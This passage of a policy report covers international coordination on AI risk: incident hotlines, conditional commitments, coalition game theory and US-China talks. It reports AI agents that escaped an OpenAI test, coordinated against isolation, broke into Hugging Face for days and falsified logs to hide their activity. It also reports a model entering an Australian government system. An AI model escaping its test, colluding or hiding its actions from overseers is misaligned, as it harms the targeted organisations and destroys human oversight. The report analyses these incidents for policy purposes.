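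Epidemics have a mixed record of prompting international agreement. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005. The regulations bind nearly every country, though some accounts count SARS as a failure because it produced no new treaty. Governments had asked for the revision in 1995, so the outbreak sped up work that had already begun. After Covid-19, governments needed more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States and left the rules on sharing pathogen samples for later. They still disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory.

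These cases suggest five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a warning:

- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments agree on what caused it.
- A body that both sides trust can bring them together.
- Somebody has a workable proposal ready, as diplomats did for the ozone layer.
- The most powerful governments expect to gain from a deal, or at least not to lose much.

The list describes a handful of famous events and is of little use for prediction. Fukushima met the second and third conditions at least as well as Chernobyl did. Chernobyl may have prompted more action because it exposed an obvious gap that governments could easily fill, the lack of any duty to warn.

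### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, with some safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and had not affected other models or data that customers use.

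Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) summarises a separate investigation by METR. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although they should have been isolated from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It warned that some activity had gone unrecorded and that it had relied partly on other AI agents to read the logs.

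OpenAI first called the hack "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, and in August it used the words "warning shot". The incident met one of the five conditions, because investigators broadly agreed on what had happened. It met few of the others, because the damage was small, no international body for AI had the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986, and the American president opposed anything that might slow the industry.

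The intrusion also left the threshold about as uncertain as before, which made it a vague warning in the terms of Hurlstone's experiment. It showed that agents could escape a test and attack a real company together, but not how much more capable they would have to be to cause a catastrophe. In November Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, put the chance of an existential disaster from AI "close to zero". But Amodei feared that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

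### The official response by December 2026

The lawsuits are the clearest consequences. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) described the first in September, and OpenAI said that suit was without merit. On 16 November California's attorney general also sued, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the "entirely foreseeable" intrusion and at least 80 other incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 losses of control, and an agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in a training run that continued for two hours before staff intervened. No court has tested these claims.

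California is seeking a court order and up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, so the order matters more. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). An order against one company would leave its rivals free to continue as before. But if the court accepted California's argument that careless testing is a public nuisance, other developers would have reason to fear similar suits.

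California also passed new binding rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills creating the first state framework for independent audits of AI. California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so the bills probably predated the intrusion. OpenAI had opposed them but withdrew its opposition after the intrusion, shortly before Newsom signed.

Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December, though members had proposed several. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a House bill on frontier models from June, a month before the intrusion. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that, by 10 September, senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill. They were considering a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring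 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) noted that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If enacted with that last provision, a law prompted partly by the intrusion could weaken the rules that California had just adopted.

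Anthropic circulated its own draft in October, based on proposals it had published earlier in the year. The draft would let the government ask a judge to stop a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The intrusion itself would have fallen far short of that standard.

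So the incident mostly made existing ideas more urgent, much as SARS did for the health regulations, but it did not settle which ideas Congress should choose. Voters added to the pressure in November, when Democrats won both chambers. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined fear of dangerous AI with complaints about data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. To pass laws, the new Congress will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

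The main federal response was voluntary. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The accord followed several AI incidents and the companies' own appeals for a slower pace, so the Hugging Face intrusion was at most one of its causes. OpenAI also promised to isolate and monitor its tests more strictly, and some companies paused part of their work.

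The most concrete result between governments was the incident alert system that Trump and Xi agreed on that same month, though it is unclear how much the intrusion influenced them. Their agreement resembles the first convention after Chernobyl, in which governments promised to warn each other of accidents long before they agreed on how to make reactors safer.

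## How a small agreement can change the other side's choice

Supporters of small agreements hope that they will affect governments' next decision, because a government that would have lost by acting alone may gain by acting once a small agreement is working. The alert system that Trump and Xi agreed on doesn't make any AI model safer, and most other small measures within governments' reach would also do little on their own about the largest dangers.

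### Dividing an exchange into steps

Suppose two governments each keep secret records of how their AI systems have failed. Each values keeping its own records secret at 6 and seeing the other's at 10. If both share their records, each gains 4. If only one shares, it loses 6 and the other gains 10. Each government does better by keeping its records secret whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

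Now suppose they divide the records into ten equal parts and swap one part at a time. A government that hands over its first part and gets nothing back loses 0.6 instead of 6, and it can stop there. If the other side first cheats on the second part, the honest government is 0.2 worse off overall, because it gained 0.4 from the first swap. If the cheating starts on the third part or later, the honest government still gains overall.

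Cheating also becomes less attractive. A government that holds back a part saves 0.6, but the other government will then stop, and the cheater loses the 0.4 it would have gained from each later swap. If at least two more swaps would have followed, it loses more than it saves.

Schelling illustrated the idea with two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) quotes his advice to divide the gift into small contributions, so that each "can try the other's good faith for a small price". He also advised negotiators facing a major issue to settle some minor ones first, for practice.

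A well-known weakness of this method is that two perfectly calculating governments would never begin if they knew there would be exactly ten swaps. Both would keep the tenth part, because there is no later swap to lose. They can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by cheating on the ninth part either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier part, and would still apply if they divided the records into a hundred parts.

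This unravelling stops if nobody knows which swap will be the last. If there is always a 60% chance of another swap, a government can expect an average of 1.5 more swaps, worth 0.6 in total, which equals what it would save by cheating. If the chance is higher, the government does better by being honest. Arrangements with no natural end, such as regular inspections, therefore have an advantage over a single exchange.

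In 2000, the economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews found another solution, a reward for finishing. Suppose each government gains an extra 1 if the whole exchange is completed, perhaps because the full set of records reveals a pattern. This bonus is far too small to make either government hand over everything at once, since holding back would save 6. But it is more than the 0.6 a government would save by keeping the last of its ten parts. Both governments therefore have a reason to hand over the last part, which removes their reason to cheat on the earlier ones.

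Duffy and colleagues tested this theory with groups of three people, who each had six chips worth 10 cents apiece. Every chip put into a group account paid 5 cents to each member, and the twelfth chip completed the project and added a bonus of 10 cents each. If everyone has to decide at once, nobody should give more than two chips to win the bonus, so the group would fall well short of twelve. But if they have four rounds, each can give one chip per round for as long as the others do. Someone who keeps to this plan ends up with 90 cents, compared with 70 for stopping in the first round and 85 for stopping in the last.

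People did give more over four rounds than in one, but apparently not for the reasons theorists proposed. The increase didn't depend on the completion bonus, or on people learning between rounds how much the group had given. Without that information, nobody can respond to the others' good faith. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) suggests that small commitments help by protecting people from giving much more than the rest of their group, but that also doesn't fit well with the increase occurring without this information.

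Proceeding in steps can also make cooperation harder. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) studies two partners who take turns paying towards a project and can't recover what they have paid. Some worthwhile projects remain unfinished. Suppose one partner has paid half the price of a bridge. That partner has as much reason to want the bridge as before, and only half the price is left to pay, so the other partner may hold out in the hope that the first will pay that too.

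A large concession can even remove the other side's reason to continue. Compte and Jehiel (2004) show in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* that concessions have to be gradual when each one improves what the other party would have if it walked away. In the exchange of records, the full deal is worth 4 to each government. If one hands over five parts at the start, the other already has 5 and does better by leaving. Halfway through a balanced exchange, each has only 2 left to gain, so neither can safely get more than two parts ahead. As the end approaches, the safe lead shrinks to less than one part.

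### How many must join

Governments and companies often say they can't act until everyone does. Schelling asked how many people have to act together to be better off than if nobody had acted, even if everyone else continues as before. This number is the size of the **minimum coalition**.

In the example of ten actors, each can pay 20 for a precaution that gives all ten a benefit of 10. If two take the precaution, each pays 20, receives 20 and breaks even. If three take it, each of them receives 30 and gains 10, so the minimum coalition is three. The other seven gain 30 each without paying anything. The three may resent this, but they are still better off than if no one had acted.

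If one of the coalition's three members left and the other two carried on, the member that left would gain another 10. But the other two would then only break even, and if they stopped as a result, the member that left would lose the 10 it gains now. The coalition can therefore hold together at three, but it won't grow, because a fourth member would pay 20 and add only 10 to its own benefit.

A coalition grows by itself only when each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther studied such a case, which they called interdependent security, using airline baggage as an example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Screening is therefore worth less to an airline when others don't do it.

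Suppose that each of ten airlines would lose 1,000 if a bomb destroyed one of its planes. An airline that doesn't screen bags faces a 10% chance of a bomb from its own passengers, and each other airline that doesn't screen adds a separate 5% chance of a bomb in a transferred bag (these risks are greatly exaggerated). An airline can lose the plane only once, so screening its own bags prevents a loss only if no transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway.

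| Other airlines that screen | Value of screening to one more airline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 |
| 4 | 77 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 9 | 100 |

If screening costs 80, no airline will start alone. The minimum coalition is two airlines, which would each gain about 16 by starting together even if nobody followed. Tipping the whole industry takes five, because each of the others would then have its own reason to follow, and soon all ten would screen.

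AI companies are in a somewhat similar position if a disaster at one of them would lead to regulation or public anger against all of them. A company then benefits less from being careful while its rivals are careless. But a careful AI company may also lose customers, whereas the airlines in this example weren't competing by skipping screening.

### A coalition that controls the chips

Some coalitions can also influence those who stay outside. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. This would be a large agreement, but the team argues that it could work without every country joining.

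The argument depends on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the chips' finest features, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies joined the agreement, outsiders would find it almost impossible to make the best chips. Members would gather their chips in monitored data centres and refuse to sell chips to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

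Members would also get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and would ban imports of AI services from non-members. Both are what Olson called selective incentives, because they give a country a reason to join, which a share in global safety does not. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would respond first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling the hardware.

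The team itself lists many of the objections. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a country outside the agreement could gain a great deal by attracting a few of them. Companies there could undercut firms that pay to follow safety rules, and those firms would then lobby their governments to stay out. Monitoring is expensive, especially for small countries and early members. A member might secretly move its research abroad. And if one country seemed close to success, others might abandon the agreement and race after it.

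Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips a project needs. The team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. That is plausible if most of the world's researchers have stopped working on algorithms, but much less so if algorithms keep improving threefold each year, as they have for the past decade. The team would therefore restrict research as well as chips, though limits on research would be far harder to police than limits on chips.

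The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with a country that breaks a shared rule. North Korea is a poor example because it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The world has lived with that failure so far, but the team believes a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, so its coalition could not allow even one such failure.

The minimum coalition for this plan also includes the United States and China, whose rivalry is the main obstacle to any halt. Under the plan, they wouldn't have to wait for the other 190 or so countries, but they would still need a way to act without each waiting for the other to go first.

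### Promises that bind only if others join

A **conditional commitment** is a promise to act only if named others, or enough others, act too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two governments, each got 4 if both held back, 2 if both raced, and nothing if it alone held back. Suppose each government can sign a promise to hold back that binds it only if its rival signs as well. If both sign, each gets 4. Otherwise they race and each gets 2. Signing therefore can't leave a government worse off, so it has no reason to wait for the other to go first.

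Private fundraisers use the same device, which economists call an assurance contract. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, charges a project's backers only if pledges reach the project's target. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the target is missed, so that they still do better than if they had not pledged. Admati and Perry similarly find that their two partners reach an efficient outcome if each has to pay only when the promised contributions cover the project's cost.

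Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of countries ratify them, and negotiators have to choose that number. If the ten actors above agree to act only when all ten have signed, each knows its signature is essential and will bring it a net gain of 80. But then a single refusal stops all ten from acting. If each has a 90% chance of signing, independently of the others, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will sign, but a 93% chance that at least eight will.

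A threshold of eight is therefore more likely to produce an agreement, but once eight have signed, the other two gain by staying out. An actor that expects this may delay, hoping to be one of the two. Negotiators can instead require specific countries to join before the agreement takes effect, choosing those whose membership matters most, but this gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries and still hasn't taken effect.

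The promise also has to be specific. A company that says only that it would stop if the others did has not committed to anything. It has to say which others must stop, what they must stop doing, who decides whether they have stopped, and how soon it would follow. Someone must also be able to verify compliance, because the two governments in the example are still tempted to sign and then race in secret when racing against a restrained rival is worth 5.

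### Learning how the other side behaves

In the earlier stag hunt, each government would hold back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would too. If both keep a small agreement for a year, each has some evidence that the other will hold back.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is willing to cooperate, which is too low to keep Washington from racing. The two then agree to notify each other of certain tests. Washington believes that a cooperative Beijing would keep this promise 95% of the time, and an uncooperative one 50% of the time. If Beijing keeps the promise, Washington's estimate that Beijing is cooperative rises from 60% to 74%, which is high enough that Washington no longer prefers to race.

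But if notification is so easy that an uncooperative Beijing would also keep the promise 95% of the time, Washington's estimate stays at 60%. A first step has to be safe enough for a cautious government to try, but inconvenient enough that a government planning to cheat might not bother with it. Regularly sharing embarrassing failures would reveal more about a government's intentions than a daily test call.

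In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Ye, Zheng and colleagues tested whether people cooperate better when the stakes rise gradually. They recruited 256 people in Beijing, mostly students, who played twelve rounds in groups of four. In each round, every member had 20 points and could contribute that round's stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone contributed nothing, the others lost their stakes. The players couldn't talk, didn't know what the later stakes would be, and learned after each round only whether all four had contributed.

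In nearly every session, the stake was 14 points from the seventh round onwards. What differed was the path to it.

| Stakes in rounds 1 to 6 | Groups in which all four paid in round 7 | Groups in which all four paid in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 every time | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 2 every time | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Ten other groups played for 14 points throughout but were paid more for turning up, and three of them succeeded in round 7. This suggests that the gradual groups probably didn't succeed just because they had accumulated more money. The gradual groups clearly did better than groups that started at 14 points. They also did better than groups that jumped from 2 to 14. That difference was statistically significant in round 7, but fell just short of the usual standard for significance over the last six rounds together.

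Much depended on the first round. More than 90% of players paid when the stake was 2 points, compared with about 60% when it was 14. If four people each have a 60% chance of paying, the chance that all four pay is 13%, but if each has a 90% chance, it is 66%. Groups that failed once rarely recovered, while groups that succeeded nearly always kept succeeding at the same stake. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of players who paid fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by 40, because a group failed if even one member didn't pay.

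Ye and colleagues then shuffled everyone into new groups. In the first round after the shuffle, 86% of those who had experienced gradually rising stakes paid, compared with 74% of the others. The difference soon disappeared as those from the gradual groups found their new partners less reliable. Trust between particular officials in Washington and Beijing may be just as hard to pass on to their successors.

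These players were in a stag hunt, since nobody could gain by holding out when the other three paid. Ye and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment on a prisoner's dilemma played twice. Starting small worked best there too, but cooperation was still low when the stakes rose. The experimenters in Beijing also set the stakes and the players had to accept them, whereas governments have to negotiate each increase. The highest stake was worth about five American cents. The safest lesson is that an early failure does lasting damage, so the first step should be one that every party is very likely to complete.

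### When short agreements discourage investment

In *Climate Contracts*, the economist Bård Harstad (2012) models countries that can agree on how much to pollute but not on how much to invest in clean technology. He finds that they invest too little when the agreement is short or about to expire. This is a reason for governments to be careful about signing a series of short agreements and negotiating a little more each time, even if small agreements are good practice for larger ones.

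A country that has invested heavily can cut its emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others ask it to make most of the cuts. Countries expect this, so they invest less. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

An AI agreement could have the same effect. Suppose a government can spend 13 on monitoring software that would cut its cost of complying with a limit on AI training by 8 in each of the next two years. Under a two-year agreement, it would save 16, for a net gain of 3. Under a one-year agreement, the other side would see at the next talks that the government could now comply more cheaply, and would demand concessions that take half of the second year's saving. The government would then save only 12, less than the software costs, so it doesn't buy the software.

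Beccherle and Tirole described countries doing more harm before negotiations to strengthen their position. Here, countries instead neglect tools that would make cooperation cheaper. Harstad concludes in *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* that this can make a short agreement worse than none.

Harstad's 2010 working paper, *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, finds that renegotiation can solve the problem of countries investing too little, if the existing agreement remains in force until the parties replace it. A country that failed to invest then finds the old limits burdensome and has to ask the others for relief, which weakens its bargaining position. Countries that foresee this invest in advance. Harstad recommends trade agreements as a model, because they usually last a long time and governments can expand them.

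The model assumes that countries will join and keep their promises, the two things governments doubt most about an AI agreement. The model also matters less for some measures, such as a crisis hotline, which needs little investment that a rival could exploit. It matters more for a limit on training, which might depend on expensive new inspection methods.

Still, the objection affects how a small agreement should be written. An expiry date makes a rule easier to accept when its value is uncertain, but everyone must renegotiate when the date arrives. Governments can keep most of the flexibility by letting the agreement continue by default, setting a date for review, and allowing any party to leave after giving notice.

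### Five questions for a first step

1. What does the first mover lose if nobody follows? A company with a three-month lead can recover from losing two weeks, but perhaps not from losing four months. If the loss would be large, the company can divide the step into smaller ones or make it conditional on others.

2. Is the step worth having alone? Protecting a model against theft helps its owner even if no competitor does the same. A measure that is useless until the last country joins is a poor place to start, because one refusal wastes everyone's effort.

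3. Can the other side see whether the first mover has complied? A government knows within minutes whether its rival has answered an urgent call, but it may never learn whether the rival has stopped a secret training run. If nobody can check, keeping the promise builds no trust and breaking it brings no penalty.

4. How many must join, and which ones? Two governments may be enough for an alert system. A ban that a single supplier can defeat needs nearly all suppliers, or control over something they all have to buy.

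5. What does the step make easier next? It might produce inspectors who have worked together, or an agreed definition of an incident. It can also make the next step harder, by giving a rival what it wanted before it has done its part, or by failing in public.

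## Crisis hotlines and incident alerts

An **incident alert channel** is an agreed line through which one government or firm warns another of a dangerous event. The one Trump and Xi agreed to create for AI is mainly meant to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other was behind it, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A mistake could be disastrous because the 2022 US nuclear posture review left room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, which may include cyberattacks, as Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*.

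### From the event to the reply

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes, gets into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts down its computers. Before Washington can tell Beijing that this was an accident, the company has to notice the escape, and it may not be the first to notice. VOA reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

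The company then has to tell its own government. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, treats this as a more urgent problem than the line itself. No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting those problems and doesn't require them to inform a regulator. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but its emergency office has no line to Beijing. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that have no right to see a company's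 logs.

When reporting is voluntary, a company that reports its own incidents risks lawsuits and bad publicity that a silent competitor avoids. Requiring every developer to report would remove most of the disadvantage of going first.

Officials who receive a report have to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, officials would report an agent that had broken in but done no damage yet, which is when a warning is most useful, but they might also send so many messages about trivial intrusions that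 the recipients stopped paying attention. Under Chan's, they would send no warning until serious harm had occurred. The two governments could combine the thresholds by sending routine notices for small intrusions and making urgent calls about anything that affects a hospital or a power grid. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

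A hotline needs someone on duty at all hours who can understand the message and has the authority to wake a superior. Governments have sent mismatched people even to scheduled talks. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion veered into politics and trade. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff. The US may struggle to supply them, since its main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

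Whoever answers a hotline also has to be sure who is calling. In November 2008, two days after gunmen attacked Mumbai, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Software that imitates voices has made such hoaxes easier. Codes and dedicated equipment can verify where a message came from, but not whether it is true.

The recipient then has to reply, usually with questions. In the hospital example, Beijing would want to know whether the agent was still active and how to shut it out, so Washington would need the company's engineers on hand. A slow exchange could be useless. An existing military pact between the two countries allows at least 48 hours for a response, according to Fortune (2023), and OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for about 60 hours. Either side might also use the line to ask about something it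 had heard. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries that spring. If it did come that close, it would have been worth quickly asking Beijing about the report.

Finally, a government takes a risk when it sends a useful warning, because the warning may reveal which systems were vulnerable, how the company detected the agent and what the model can do. Triolo says the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information. A short standard form would limit what the sender reveals, because it could cover only when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether the danger continues and what the recipient should do. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, exchange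 short formatted messages around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks preparing similar messages for AI could push governments to settle technical and procedural questions they have so far avoided.

A warning depends on six steps: noticing, reporting, deciding, reaching the recipient, proving who is calling, and replying. A failure at any step can stop the warning or make it useless. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exchange succeeds 53% of the time. If companies report only 30% of escapes and the other steps still work 90% of the time, the success rate falls to 18%. A line that always reached the recipient would raise that to 20%, while raising the reporting rate to 90% would bring it back to 53%.

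### When lines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line, which operators tested every hour, used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters.

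The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbours. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American carriers in the Mediterranean sent aircraft towards the ship, and the Soviet navy nearby could have taken this for the start of an American intervention. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The hotline suited this incident well because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, could explain it in a few sentences and had to convince only one government.

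Washington used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and War on the Rocks reports that it has been used dozens of times in total. In 2013 the two countries extended the risk reduction centres' role to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The message contained nothing Putin didn't already know, and most of the interference had happened by then.

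Preventing incidents between warships took more than a hotline. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships shadowed each other closely, practised attacks on each other and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, each navy told its captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. This worked well partly because each navy commanded all the ships whose behaviour it had promised to change. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has similar command over an AI company, and an AI agent that has escaped human control may not obey anyone.

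India and Pakistan have a direct line between their heads of military operations, and the two offices normally speak every week. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile, drone and air strikes, the Pakistani general called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 pm Indian time, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 pm. American officials had been telephoning both governments, so the line did not produce the truce by itself, and each side accused the other of violations within hours. But the generals had the authority to order a halt and already knew how to reach each other. They spoke again two days later.

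The same hotline didn't help in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had failed to warn it, and India publicly acknowledged the accident two days after the launch. India had the means to warn Pakistan but didn't decide to do so. An escaped AI agent would be more like that accidental launch than like a war.

### When they failed

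Chinese officials have often let American calls go unanswered. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. Fortune reports that military officials from the two countries talked some 24 hours later.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' defense chiefs did not hold substantive talks again until April 2024.

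China had decided not to talk, so better equipment would not have helped. Chinese officials have long suspected that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast, because it could call if something went wrong. This objection is weaker for AI accidents. When an American company's AI agent causes the trouble, the United States will be calling with an explanation that China wants, so China has more reason to answer.

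The slow warning to Australia in 2026 had a different cause. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients.

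Australia and the United States are close allies, with secure lines between their leaders, armed forces and intelligence agencies. But the two governments could not use those lines to discuss the incident until someone at OpenAI reported it, and no US federal law required a report. If the agent had entered a Chinese portal instead, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would also have depended on OpenAI reporting the incident.

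### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade negotiations, took charge of them. China's commerce ministry says they held the first session in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. When Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

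*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese one uses AI. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference in wording is probably harmless, since Trump applies the term to the whole technology, but an official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could argue that an ordinary model's failure was not an "SI incident".

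The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary mentioned only the risks and benefits of AI. Its foreign ministry calls the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump rejects any such international control.

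Both governments have accepted that the channel should exist, and they have named the two men who lead the talks. They have not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that either government could currently assure the other that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He still considers a hotline "a step in the right direction".

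There may also be a second line, between the two countries' armed forces. China's foreign ministry said in September that the countries would sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials would need to know in advance which line to use if an AI agent got into a military network.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent's main news was a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which appeared in no written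 statement from the talks. Neither government has since announced that the channel is open. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Because the channel is tied to the trade talks, it has both leaders' attention but is also exposed to trade disputes. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Washington took steps to tighten its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

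In August 2022, China cancelled meetings with the United States under a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea, in protest at the American politician Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The meetings resumed only in 2024. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless take that agreement as a model. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. China evidently saw more value in protesting in 2022, which is a reason to keep the AI channel's staff separate from the trade negotiators.

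### A cheap habit or the wrong tool?

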